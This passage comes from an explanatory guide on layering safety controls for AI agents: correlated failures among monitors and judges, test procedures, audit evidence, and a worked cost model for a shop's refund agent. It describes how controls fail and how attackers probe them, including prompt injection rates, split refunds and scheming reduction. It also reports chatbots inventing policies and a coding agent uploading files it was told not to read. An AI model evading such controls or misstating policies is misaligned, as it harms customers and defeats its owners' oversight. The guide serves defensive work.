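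The assumptions behind a proof can be wrong too. While verifying xv6, the researchers found a bug in the standard formal model of the processor, which they had assumed was correct.

Other results suggest large savings, though not full automation. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from seL4. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a different selection of theorems. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software, including encryption. Human supervision cost roughly 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. For much of the code, however, the proofs ruled out only run-time errors, and tests or human review caught some defects that the proofs missed.

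*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to trust. A person still has to decide whether the theorem expresses the property the owner needs. This is manageable for a small policy engine or a refund gate, which makes them good candidates for AI-assisted proof. It is much harder for a complete agent with a browser and dozens of tools.

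### Why a proof cannot certify a harmless answer

To prove that a model's answers are harmless, someone would first have to define "harmless" in mathematical terms. The definition would have to account for who reads the answer, what they already know and what they do next. A sentence stating the maximum safe dose of a medicine is useful to a nurse, but it could also help someone plan an overdose. The text is identical in both cases, so no check on the text alone can classify both correctly.

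Engineers can prove that a system satisfies a concrete proxy for a safety property, such as avoiding a list of banned words, but the proof covers only the proxy. They could also prove that the system never releases an answer unless a classifier has approved it, but this would not make the classifier any more accurate. Attestation can establish which model and classifier produced a result, but not whether the result is safe to act on.

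Agents' plans raise similar difficulties. Dantas and colleagues found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable while preserving the intended meaning of the rules and the agent's usefulness. Proof works best for the parts of a system whose correct behaviour engineers can define exactly. For a customer-service agent, they could prove that the payment system never receives a request for a refund above $50, whatever the model writes, but not that the agent's reply to a distressed customer will do no harm.

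## Combining controls and testing that they work

A proof that no refund above $50 reaches the payment system does not prevent a leak of customer records, so most owners need several controls. Several controls can also cover the same danger, so that the system can stay safe when one of them fails. Engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI systems need it because no single technique guarantees enough safety. A second control adds less protection the more often it misses the same actions as the first.

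### When miss rates multiply

Suppose a forbidden action has to get past two controls, and each misses 10% of such actions. If their failures are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

Now suppose a fifth of each control's failures have a cause that makes both fail at once. Let $p$ be the miss rate of each control and $\beta$ the shared fraction of its failures. The common cause defeats both controls in $\beta p$ of cases, and the remaining failures coincide only by chance:

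$$m = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2 = 0.2 \times 0.1 + (0.8 \times 0.1)^2 = 0.0264$$

The pair misses about 2.6%, and three-quarters of that comes from the common cause. $\beta$, which reliability engineers call the beta factor, matters more as controls improve. If each control missed only 1%, with the same $\beta$, the pair would miss 0.21%, about 20 times the 0.01% you get by multiplying the two miss rates.

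Controls can share failures for several reasons:

- The same base model. A classifier built on the agent's own model may misread a user's permission in the same way as the agent.
- The same training data. Two companies' models may both have learned from examples that treat a risky command as routine.
- The same input. If a command's text hides its effect, every control that reads only the text lacks the fact it needs.
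- The same administrator. One person can put the same mistake into two rule files, or switch off both controls to fix an urgent problem.

Shared infrastructure has a similar effect. In July 2026, for example, a shared package service gave many of OpenAI's sandboxes a route to the internet.

Even without these causes, some actions are harder to recognise. Suppose 10% of forbidden actions are hard to recognise, and each of two controls misses 64% of those and 4% of the rest. Each control then misses 10% overall. Both miss 0.1 × 0.64² + 0.9 × 0.04² = 4.2% of forbidden actions, even if their errors are independent within each group.

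### Measurements of shared errors

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by writing several versions of each. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. It also cites a study in which Nogueira and colleagues tested programs that 12 language models wrote for 224 problems. Taking a majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

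*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the most direct measurement for agents. It compares 174 text-matching rules with four language models acting as judges, using 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a control should block. The table shows two of the pairs, along with the same calculation for the classifier and human testers in Anthropic's approval study.

| Pair of controls | Miss rates alone | Joint rate if independent | Observed joint rate |
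|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Classifier and human testers | 11.0% and 86.4% | 9.5% | 10.4% (110 of 1,053) |

When one of the two judges missed an action, the other missed it about half the time, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 46% in the formula above. The combined miss rate of the rules and the judge was close to the product of their separate miss rates. The same was true of Anthropic's classifier and testers, but the testers caught too little to help much, so a second control has to be effective as well as different from the first.

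Yang converts a joint miss rate into the number of independent controls that would produce it. For controls with the same miss rate $p$ and a joint miss rate $m$, the number is:

$$n = \frac{\ln m}{\ln p}$$

The invented pair that misses 2.6% is worth $\ln 0.0264 / \ln 0.1 \approx 1.6$ controls. If requests for human review count as misses, any two of Yang's four main judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 controls, and all four together were worth only 1.65. The rules plus one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, since a judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were together worth 1.26.

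A control's score on its own was also a poor guide to what it added to a system. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but it caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through, so it would not have made a system with both layers safer. This supports pairing a hard mechanism with a soft one where the property allows both. For hateful speech, for example, Baracaldo considers a word list and a trained classifier suitable together.

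There are good reasons to be cautious about Yang's numbers. The tests included no attacks adapted to the controls, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The rules missed 52.9% of the forbidden actions in a set about cloud systems, which they were not written to cover. In a set of risky code from another research team, every control missed most cases, and the rules and judges had many more failures in common. Yang also could not establish that the rules and judges were independent, because the statistical intervals were too wide.

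More testing may not show whether strong controls fail separately. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that the correlation between safeguards' failures becomes uninformative when one safeguard almost never fails, because there are too few failures to compare. A measured correlation near zero may then mean only that the test was too easy. The owner has better reason to expect the controls to fail separately if they use different information, run on different infrastructure and have different administrators.

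### Cheap hard checks first

If an action runs only when every control allows it, the order of the controls affects how much computation and human review they require, but not their combined miss rate. Suppose code checks all 200,000 of the coding agent's yearly calls. It allows 180,000 that can only read harmless files, refuses 1,000 that break a fixed rule, and passes the remaining 19,000 to a classifier, which refers 200 of them to a person.

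At 10 seconds each, the 200 decisions take about 33 minutes a year. A person who reviewed every call would need 556 hours, which would cost about $33,000 at $60 an hour. The classifier's computing cost falls from $400 to $38. If it wrongly blocks 0.5% of calls, its false blocks fall from about 1,000 to 95, though the error rate may be higher on the riskier calls that remain.

If an early check wrongly allows an action outright, no later control can correct the mistake. Code should therefore give a final "allow" only to actions that cannot cause the harm in question. The owner should also measure the classifier and the reviewers on the cases that reach them, which are likely to be harder than average.

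### Logs and backups the agent cannot reach

Some forbidden actions will get through, so the system needs a record of what happened and a way to undo it. The harness should send each proposed action, verdict and result to a log that the agent's account cannot change. Backups need the same separation, because they protect little if the credential that can delete the database can also delete them.

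Recovery reduces the harm per failure, $H$, but not the miss rate. Suppose a good backup cuts the cost of a deletion from $10,000 to $500. With the classifier that misses 1 deletion in 50, the expected yearly loss is then 20 × 0.02 × $500 = $200, which is the company's limit. If one restoration in ten fails, the average cost per deletion rises to $1,450 and the yearly loss to $580. Staff should therefore practise restoring the whole database and measure how long it takes. The interval between backups also matters, since the company loses any work done after the last one.

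Backups don't help once data has left the company. *AI Agent Governance*, by Roy and Narang, describes what a security team has to do after an agent exposes a login key: find out what left the machine, replace the key and check whether anyone used it. Short-lived credentials make this easier, but the team still can't recall leaked data such as a customer list.

### Silent configuration failures

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, lets a company set rules for all its developers in one file. The file can restrict which plugins they install and stop them from switching off approval prompts. Copilot fetches the file when a user signs in and refreshes it every hour, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026).

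On 25 September 2026, GitHub added a validator that checks the file for errors. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, by Convective, a consultancy that sells related services, quotes GitHub's explanation that malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". The file is in JSON format, so one missing comma can make all of it unreadable. An administrator could make that mistake and get no warning, because the agents would keep working, just as they would under a working control that nothing had tested yet.

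A validator catches errors in the file, but a valid file can still leave gaps. GitHub's own documentation contains several examples:

- The setting that stopped users from switching off all prompts at once did not block separate options that granted broad permission for tools or file locations, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference* as it stood in July 2026.
- When the file became generally available on 1 July, it applied to the command-line program and one code editor. GitHub (2026) added the desktop app and the cloud agent on 27 July.
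- If a developer belongs to several teams, Copilot combines the teams' settings by taking the least restrictive value of each, as GitHub (2026) explains. Adding someone to a second team can therefore loosen the rules, except where the company has locked a setting. In Cedar, by contrast, the stricter rule wins.
- In November 2025, GitHub (2025) corrected a fault in how Copilot handled policies that a company had left unset. The correction did not change affected policies that were already switched on.

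GitHub also warns that settings can drift if too many people can change them. But giving one person sole control gives the controls a shared cause of failure, so it is safer to let a few people propose changes and require a second person to approve each one.

### A test procedure

The tests should cover every safety property on the owner's list. For the rule that the coding agent never deletes live data, they would go as follows, on a full copy of the system with dummy records:

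1. Attempt the forbidden action directly, without the model. A tester sends the delete command from the agent's environment with the agent's own credentials, then inspects the database. If the model were involved, it might decline to try, and the test would pass even with no control in place. The tester also sends a permitted command, because a refusal proves nothing if the connection is down.
2. Break the control. The tester stops the policy engine, delays its answer past the time limit and damages the rule file. Each time, the deletion should fail and someone should receive an alert. Convective reports that Copilot's local sandbox stops with an error when it cannot start, whereas some tools carry on without one.
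3. Try other routes to the same effect. The agent might delete data through a script, another tool, a second agent or a change that someone later publishes. The tester repeats the attempt by each route and in each place the agent can run. Copilot's local sandbox, for instance, does not cover cloud sessions.
4. Measure false blocks on real traffic. The control runs in the background and records what it would have blocked. Staff need to read only those actions, which is about 50 in 10,000 at a rate of 0.5%.
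5. Repeat the tests after every change of model, tool or configuration. A script can run most of them in minutes.

The search for other routes should include the harness itself. In a Docker blog post that recommends the company's products, Roy and Narang describe a July 2026 investigation of Grok Build, xAI's command-line coding agent. A researcher who monitored its network traffic found that the program was uploading whole code repositories in the background, including files the model had been told not to read and fake secrets the researcher had planted. A test of the model's tool calls alone would have missed the uploads. According to the researcher's timeline, xAI's servers stopped them on 13 July.

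Testers should record every control's verdict on every attempt, even after one control has refused. Otherwise, they won't know whether the others would have worked. They can then count the attempts that all the controls missed instead of multiplying the individual miss rates, and apply the 3/n bound to the whole combination if it missed nothing. They also have to decide what counts as a stop. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of forbidden actions if requests for human review counted as catches, and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower figure is fair only if a person answers those requests, and usually correctly.

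An owner may not know that a model has changed. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one judge, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of these, the only sign was a field recording which model had replied. Error rates can differ widely between versions. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 forbidden actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. Even results recorded under the same version changed with the test conditions. Sonnet 4.6 raised 76 false alarms on 379 legitimate actions in one collection and 6 in another. The harness should log the model's exact version on every call, and the tests of soft controls should also run on a regular schedule.

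### Evidence for an outside reviewer

A written policy shows only what the owner intended, so an outside reviewer needs evidence that the controls work in the live system. Roy and Narang point out that SOC 2, a common type of audit for technology companies, examines whether the relevant controls operate as described. The reviewer should choose some of the test cases and watch them run, because the owner may have tuned the controls to the cases in its own report.

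| Control | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Prompt and training | The full prompt, the model version that answered, and failure rates over repeated trials, including trials with errors and planted text |
| Classifier | Misses on actions the agent really attempted, with the number of cases; false blocks on real traffic; the treatment of requests for review |
| Rules in code | The rules in force, a list of every tool and enforcement point, and records of direct attempts and of tests with the engine stopped |
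| Labels on data | Every data source with its label, and what happens to a source that has none |
| Sandbox, credentials and network | Settings exported from the running system, failed attempts to cross each limit, and a list of places the limits do not cover |
| Human approval | The share of planted dangerous requests that reviewers refused, the number of requests per day, and examples of what reviewers see |
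| Hardware and proofs | A fresh attestation report checked against approved versions; the exact statement proved, its assumptions and the version it covers |
| Logs and backups | Proof that the agent's account cannot alter them, and the date, duration and result of the last full restoration |
| The whole combination | The number of test attempts that passed every control, and what has changed since the test |

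## Choosing controls for a refund agent, step by step

Engineers who protect workers from machines and chemicals consider remedies in a fixed order called the hierarchy of controls. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, ranks five levels from most to least effective. The agent examples in the table are analogies and are not part of NIOSH's list.

| Level | Workplace example | Example for an agent |
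|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Withdraw the right to delete data |
| Substitution | Use plant-based ink instead of solvent-based ink | Replace general database access with a function that reads one order |
| Engineering controls | Install a barrier or ventilation | Refuse large refunds in code |
| Administrative controls | Train workers and rotate jobs | Write prompt instructions; ask a person to approve |
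| Personal protective equipment | Wear gloves | Keep backups that limit the damage |

NIOSH ranks elimination, substitution and engineering controls highest because they depend little on what people do. Elimination and substitution can be hard to fit into an existing process, but during design they may be the simplest and cheapest options. The best time to remove an agent's permissions is before launch, when nobody relies on them yet.

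*System Safety* (2012), a US Department of Defense standard for military equipment, ranks controls in a similar order. It does not let engineers record a hazard as eliminated because of training or warnings, however extensive, and a prompt instruction is comparable to a warning sign.

In *hierarchy of controls*, Schwab applies the order to software teams and warns that teams who aim only for defence in depth tend to pile up weak controls. For example, they may work hard to secure sensitive data that they could stop keeping.

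### A selection rule

NIOSH's order ranks controls by effectiveness, but an owner also has to consider cost. For each safety property, the owner can take these steps:

1. Remove any capability that the task does not need, or replace it with a narrower one.
2. If the danger remains, use the cheapest hard mechanism that the property allows and that meets the target failure rate.
3. Use soft mechanisms for whatever stays fuzzy, and measure how often they fail.

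Removing a capability that the task needs can make an agent almost useless. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that checks every tool call against written rules. In one experiment, agents could read a customer's records but not change anything. The success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where the legitimate tasks required no changes, their success rate stayed the same. The agents used five fairly small Qwen models, so the exact rates may not apply to larger ones.

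### Where the hierarchy fits AI systems badly

The traditional order rests on the assumption that protection built into a product will probably keep working, whereas guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains why this assumption is doubtful for AI models. Filtering dangerous material out of training data resembles inherently safe design, but it seems to work better for complex scientific knowledge than for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Unlearning methods suppress an ability in a trained model in most situations, but adversaries can easily restore it.

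A change inside the model can therefore be less reliable than a database permission outside it, even though the change is closer to the source of the danger. Training often leaves some risk that the developer has to accept. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites a training method that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%.

Elimination is also impossible when the hazard is part of the product. A shop cannot remove a support agent's ability to write misleading sentences without removing its ability to write. With substitution, the new model may make mistakes that the old one did not. NIOSH advises comparing the risks of a substitute with those of the original, which for a model means repeating the tests.

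Finally, an attacker searches for gaps in a barrier, unlike a toxic chemical. A control that works well against accidents may therefore need to be ranked much higher or lower when someone is trying to defeat it.

### The shop and its assumed figures

Consider a shop whose support agent handles 20,000 conversations a month. It reads orders, issues refunds and answers questions by chat. The shop wants to enforce five properties:

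- No refund above $200 without approval.
- No access to another customer's record.
- No customer data sent outside.
- No deletion of production data.
- No misleading or abusive replies.

All the figures for this shop are illustrative. A day's work costs $480, or eight hours at $60 an hour. Unless stated otherwise, a prompt instruction fails 1% of the times it is needed. This rate is optimistic, since the average model in IH-Benchmark broke a system rule in about 15% of the cases where the rule conflicted with a user's request.

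The failure rates for code are even less certain. According to the Department of Defense, engineers cannot use historical data to estimate the probability that a single software function will fail. The shop should use its assumed rates to compare options, then test the live system.

### Refunds above $200

Suppose 400 conversations a month seek an excessive refund, and each wrong refund costs $500. With only a prompt instruction, the expected result is:

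$$400 \times 0.01 = 4 \text{ wrong refunds a month} \qquad 4 \times 500 = 2{,}000 \text{ dollars a month}$$

The agent's job includes refunds, so the shop cannot remove the capability. A check in code takes about two days to build, or $960, and recovers its cost in about two weeks. Ignoring upkeep, the prompt would be cheaper over the first year only if its failure rate were below:

$$\frac{960}{400 \times 12 \times 500} = 0.0004$$

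That is 1 failure in 2,500 attempts. To support such a claim, the shop would have to run 7,500 trials without a failure and repeat them for every new model.

Staff still have to approve the larger refunds. At two minutes each, 400 requests a month take about 13 hours and cost $800. This barely affects the comparison, because the prompt would also instruct the agent to refer these requests to staff.

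The code should tie each approval to one order and one amount, and accept it only once. Sankar and colleagues do this for customers' confirmations. Their monitor also records a permitted call before the tool runs, so if the payment system doesn't respond, the agent can't repeat a single-use operation while its outcome is unknown.

A refusal should explain what to do next. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service tests, agents without the monitor completed 72.7% of tasks and made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data. Agents with the monitor made none. They completed 68.9% of tasks when the monitor only refused, and 70.9% when it also identified the broken rule and gave a hint. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also reports that checks on airline and retail agents improved compliance without reducing task success when agents broke the rules.

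A limit on each refund does not limit the total refunded. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) describes an agent that places a series of orders, each below the approval threshold, while nothing tracks the total. Similarly, three refunds of less than $200 each could add up to $500. The shop's check should therefore add up all refunds on the order and, separately, all refunds to the customer over the past 30 days.

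Testers should try amounts just below, exactly at and just above the limit. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund tool with a limit of "$500 or less", but the sample rule permits only amounts below 500, so it would wrongly block a refund of exactly $500. This error costs the shop little, but wrongly allowing a refund could cost much more.

If the finished check fails once in 10,000 attempts, the shop can expect 0.04 wrong refunds a month, or about $20. The check does not prevent an undeserved refund of $150, because the property does not forbid it. It also cannot correct a bad decision by the person who approves a request.

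### Deletion of production data

Suppose the agent has permission to delete production data and does so once in 100,000 conversations:

$$\frac{20{,}000 \times 12}{100{,}000} = 2.4 \text{ deletions a year}$$

The agent does not need this permission to answer questions or issue refunds. Withdrawing it takes an hour and costs $60, which the shop recovers within a year if a deletion costs more than $25. The shop therefore does not need a precise estimate of the harm, which would be hard to make.

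The alternatives are also much harder to test. To show that a prompt keeps deletions below 1 in 100,000 conversations, the shop would need 300,000 conversations without a deletion, or 15 months of traffic. A tester can check the permission in minutes by attempting a deletion on a copy.

Customers sometimes ask the shop to erase their data. The agent can have a function that only adds the request to a queue, and separate software can erase the data after checking the customer's identity.

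Without delete rights, the agent can still destroy information by overwriting it. If it can edit a delivery address, it can blank the address out. The shop should let the agent change only a few fields, and should keep the old values. Someone might also restore the delete permission by mistake. If the agent had that permission 1% of the time, the expected rate would be 0.024 deletions a year, or about one every 40 years. The shop should still keep backups outside the agent's reach.

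### Access to another customer's record

An agent can open the wrong record when a customer mistypes an order number or asks about a neighbour's parcel. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service tests, the monitor stopped 1,702 calls, 268 of which involved something the customer did not own.

Suppose this danger arises in 200 conversations a month, and each exposed record costs the shop $300.

| Candidate | Wrong records opened each month | Expected monthly loss | Cost to set up |
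|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | 2 | $600 | A few minutes |
| Code that compares the record's owner with the signed-in customer | 0.02 | $6 | $480 |
| Separate credential for each conversation, limited to one customer's data | Below 0.02 | Below $6 | $1,440 |

The comparison in code is clearly the best value by expected loss, since the separate credential can save at most another $6 a month. But a fault in the harness could expose thousands of records at once. A shop that holds medical information should probably pay for the credential, because the database would enforce the limit even if the harness failed to run the comparison.

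Neither hard mechanism stops someone who has stolen a customer's password. If this happens in one conversation in 5,000, the shop will have four cases a month, 200 times as many as the check in code lets through. Once the shop has added that check, it would do better to spend money on login security, such as requiring a second proof of identity before the agent reveals an address.

### Customer data sent outside

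The shop needs the property that information about a customer goes only to that customer, through the chat or an address already on file. A broader rule that the agent sends nothing outside the company after reading a record would prevent it from answering the customer.

The agent does not need to browse the web or email arbitrary addresses, so the shop can remove both capabilities. Suppose 50 conversations a month contain a request or planted text that would cause a leak if the agent complied, and each leak costs $2,000. The table compares removing the capabilities with two softer options.

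| Candidate | Leaks each month | Expected monthly loss | Other monthly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | 0.5 | $1,000 | None |
| Prompt and classifier | 0.05 | $100 | $400 for false blocks |
| Prompt and fixed recipients, with no browsing | 0.005 | $10 | $200 for work by staff |

The classifier misses 10% of the leaks that get past the prompt and wrongly blocks 0.4% of conversations, at a cost of $5 each. The fixed recipients are misconfigured 1% of the time, and the prompt still offers some protection when that happens. Staff handle 40 legitimate requests a month to send documents elsewhere, which also cost $5 each.

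Restricting the recipients takes three days of work, which costs $1,440. It then costs $290 a month less to run than the classifier, so the savings cover the $1,440 in about five months, even if the classifier costs nothing to install. Trust labels could let the agent safely send some documents to other recipients, but the extra work is hard to justify for 40 requests a month.

Data can still leak by other routes. The harness should remove links to unapproved addresses from chat replies, and the tool should leave out any private staff notes in the customer's own record. Unless the shop runs its own model, the model provider also receives the text of every conversation. The shop has to name that provider as a permitted recipient and control by contract what it may do with the data.

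### Misleading or abusive replies

False statements can be expensive even if the agent never makes a forbidden tool call. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees. The airline's chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-price ticket, but no such policy existed. In 2025 a support bot at Cursor, the AI coding company, invented a rule that limited each subscription to one device.

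Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* reports a more extreme case, based on an unverified Reddit post. A UK shop owner wrote that a chatbot had offered a customer 80% off, and that the customer then placed an order worth more than £8,000. A limit on refunds would not have prevented the chatbot from offering the discount.

No code can reliably recognise every misleading reply, but the shop can enforce part of the property in code. When a customer asks about refund rules or deadlines, the harness can insert approved text word for word. It can also take the refund amount from the payment system instead of letting the model write it.

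Suppose that with only a prompt, 100 conversations a month contain a misleading reply, and each costs $20 on average. A classifier that catches half of them would leave 50. If approved text first prevents 60 of the 100, the same classifier would leave 20, which would cost $400 a month. The classifier would also wrongly block 0.5% of conversations, or 100 a month, which would cost $200 to handle at $2 each. It can also screen for abuse, with a word list as a cheap supplement.

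Sankar and colleagues' results suggest that substantial risk can remain after an owner adds rules in code. A language model judge found policy violations in 9.7% of episodes without the monitor and 6.5% with it and its hints. The judge also considered requirements that the formal rules did not cover. It sometimes lacked relevant evidence, so these rates are approximate.

To estimate how many misleading conversations remain, staff could read 300 randomly chosen conversations a month. At two minutes each, this would cost $600. But if only 20 of the 20,000 conversations are misleading, the sample will contain one about every three months. Staff should therefore also read complaints, as well as replies that the classifier scored just below its blocking threshold. They will find more mistakes this way, but they can estimate how common mistakes are only from the random sample.

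### The complete set of controls

| Property | Control | Expected failure | Cost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund above $200 without approval | Code check on total refunds; staff approve larger ones | 0.04 a month | $960 once; $800 a month for approvals | Try amounts around the limit, negative amounts, split refunds and simultaneous requests |
| No access to another customer's record | Code compares the record's owner with the login | 0.02 a month, plus 4 stolen logins | $480 once | Request another test customer's order through every tool |
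| No customer data sent outside | Fixed recipients, no browsing, filtered links | 0.005 a month | $1,440 once; $200 a month | Try to send a dummy record by every route |
| No deletion of production data | Database account without delete rights; limited edits | 0.024 a year | $60 once | Attempt deletion and overwriting on a copy; restore a backup |
| No misleading or abusive replies | Approved text, prompt and classifier | 20 misleading replies a month | $1,920 once; $800 a month | Read random conversations, complaints and borderline replies |

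Excluding deletions and stolen logins, expected losses would be $5,600 a month with the prompt alone and about $436 with the full set of controls. The full set costs $1,000 a month to run, not counting the approvals, and recovers its $4,860 set-up cost in a little over a month. Misleading replies account for $400 of the remaining monthly loss, and stolen logins, if counted, would add another $1,200, so stronger refund or record checks would save very little.

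The checks on refunds, records and recipients all run in the harness, so one fault could disable all of them. A $200 refund limit in the payment provider's settings would be a useful second barrier. Staff would use a separate account for larger refunds.

The shop should also compare the payment provider's records with the agent's log every month, taking care to match each call with its own result. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) found that the original labels for a set of customer-service logs had matched some completed actions with unrelated results, because most of the logs reused call identifiers. An auditor who makes this mistake could conclude that a forbidden refund failed when the shop had paid it.

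### When circumstances change

A small team with 2,000 conversations a month would expect 0.4 wrong refunds and a $200 loss each month. The two-day check would take almost five months to recover its cost. The team could instead give the agent a payment account with a $200 limit per refund and handle larger refunds itself. A team of any size should remove the agent's delete rights, because that takes only an hour.

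A team can use a managed service instead of building its own policy engine. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes one that translates rules from ordinary language into the Cedar policy language and checks tool calls outside the agent's code. Someone on the team still has to read the resulting rules, because models often make mistakes in this kind of translation.

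A model can also help the team find hazards it has missed. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. GPT-4o listed 1,159 possible hazards in a few minutes for under $2, and the researchers helped it merge them into 50. This result comes from one example, and people still had to judge which hazards were important.

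Hostile users try for excessive refunds more often, and the prompt fails on a larger share of their attempts. If users sought an excessive refund in 4,000 conversations a month and the prompt failed in 10% of them, the shop would lose $200,000 a month. Other soft defences may not help enough. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that two defences reduced retail agents' failures under sustained manipulation by only about 8% to 9% on average.

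The code check would still enforce the $200 limit, but attackers would start asking for $199. The shop should therefore verify eligibility in code for every refund, for example by requiring a record that the returned goods have arrived. It should also cap the agent's total daily refunds. A $5,000 cap would limit the loss from an undiscovered gap, though attackers could use it up and force honest customers to wait for staff.

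If the agent also controlled a physical machine, such as a robot arm that sorts returned goods, expected financial loss would be the wrong basis for the decision. The Department of Defense classifies any hazard that could kill someone as catastrophic, and advises against relying only on signs, procedures, training or protective equipment for such hazards. By analogy, neither a prompt nor a rule that someone must approve each movement would be enough. The owner could use a motor too weak to cause serious injury, or a fence with a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the gate.

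The standard also considers how much control the software has. If the software alone controls a catastrophic hazard, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. They cannot analyse a language model's behaviour the way they analyse ordinary code. If there is redundant, independent protection against each dangerous condition, the required scrutiny falls by one level and engineers no longer have to analyse the code.

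Failing closed also means something different for a machine. Refusing a refund leaves the money where it is, but cutting power to a robot arm could make it drop a heavy load. The engineer has to define a safe state for each situation, such as lowering the load before the motor stops, and test that the machine reaches it without the agent.
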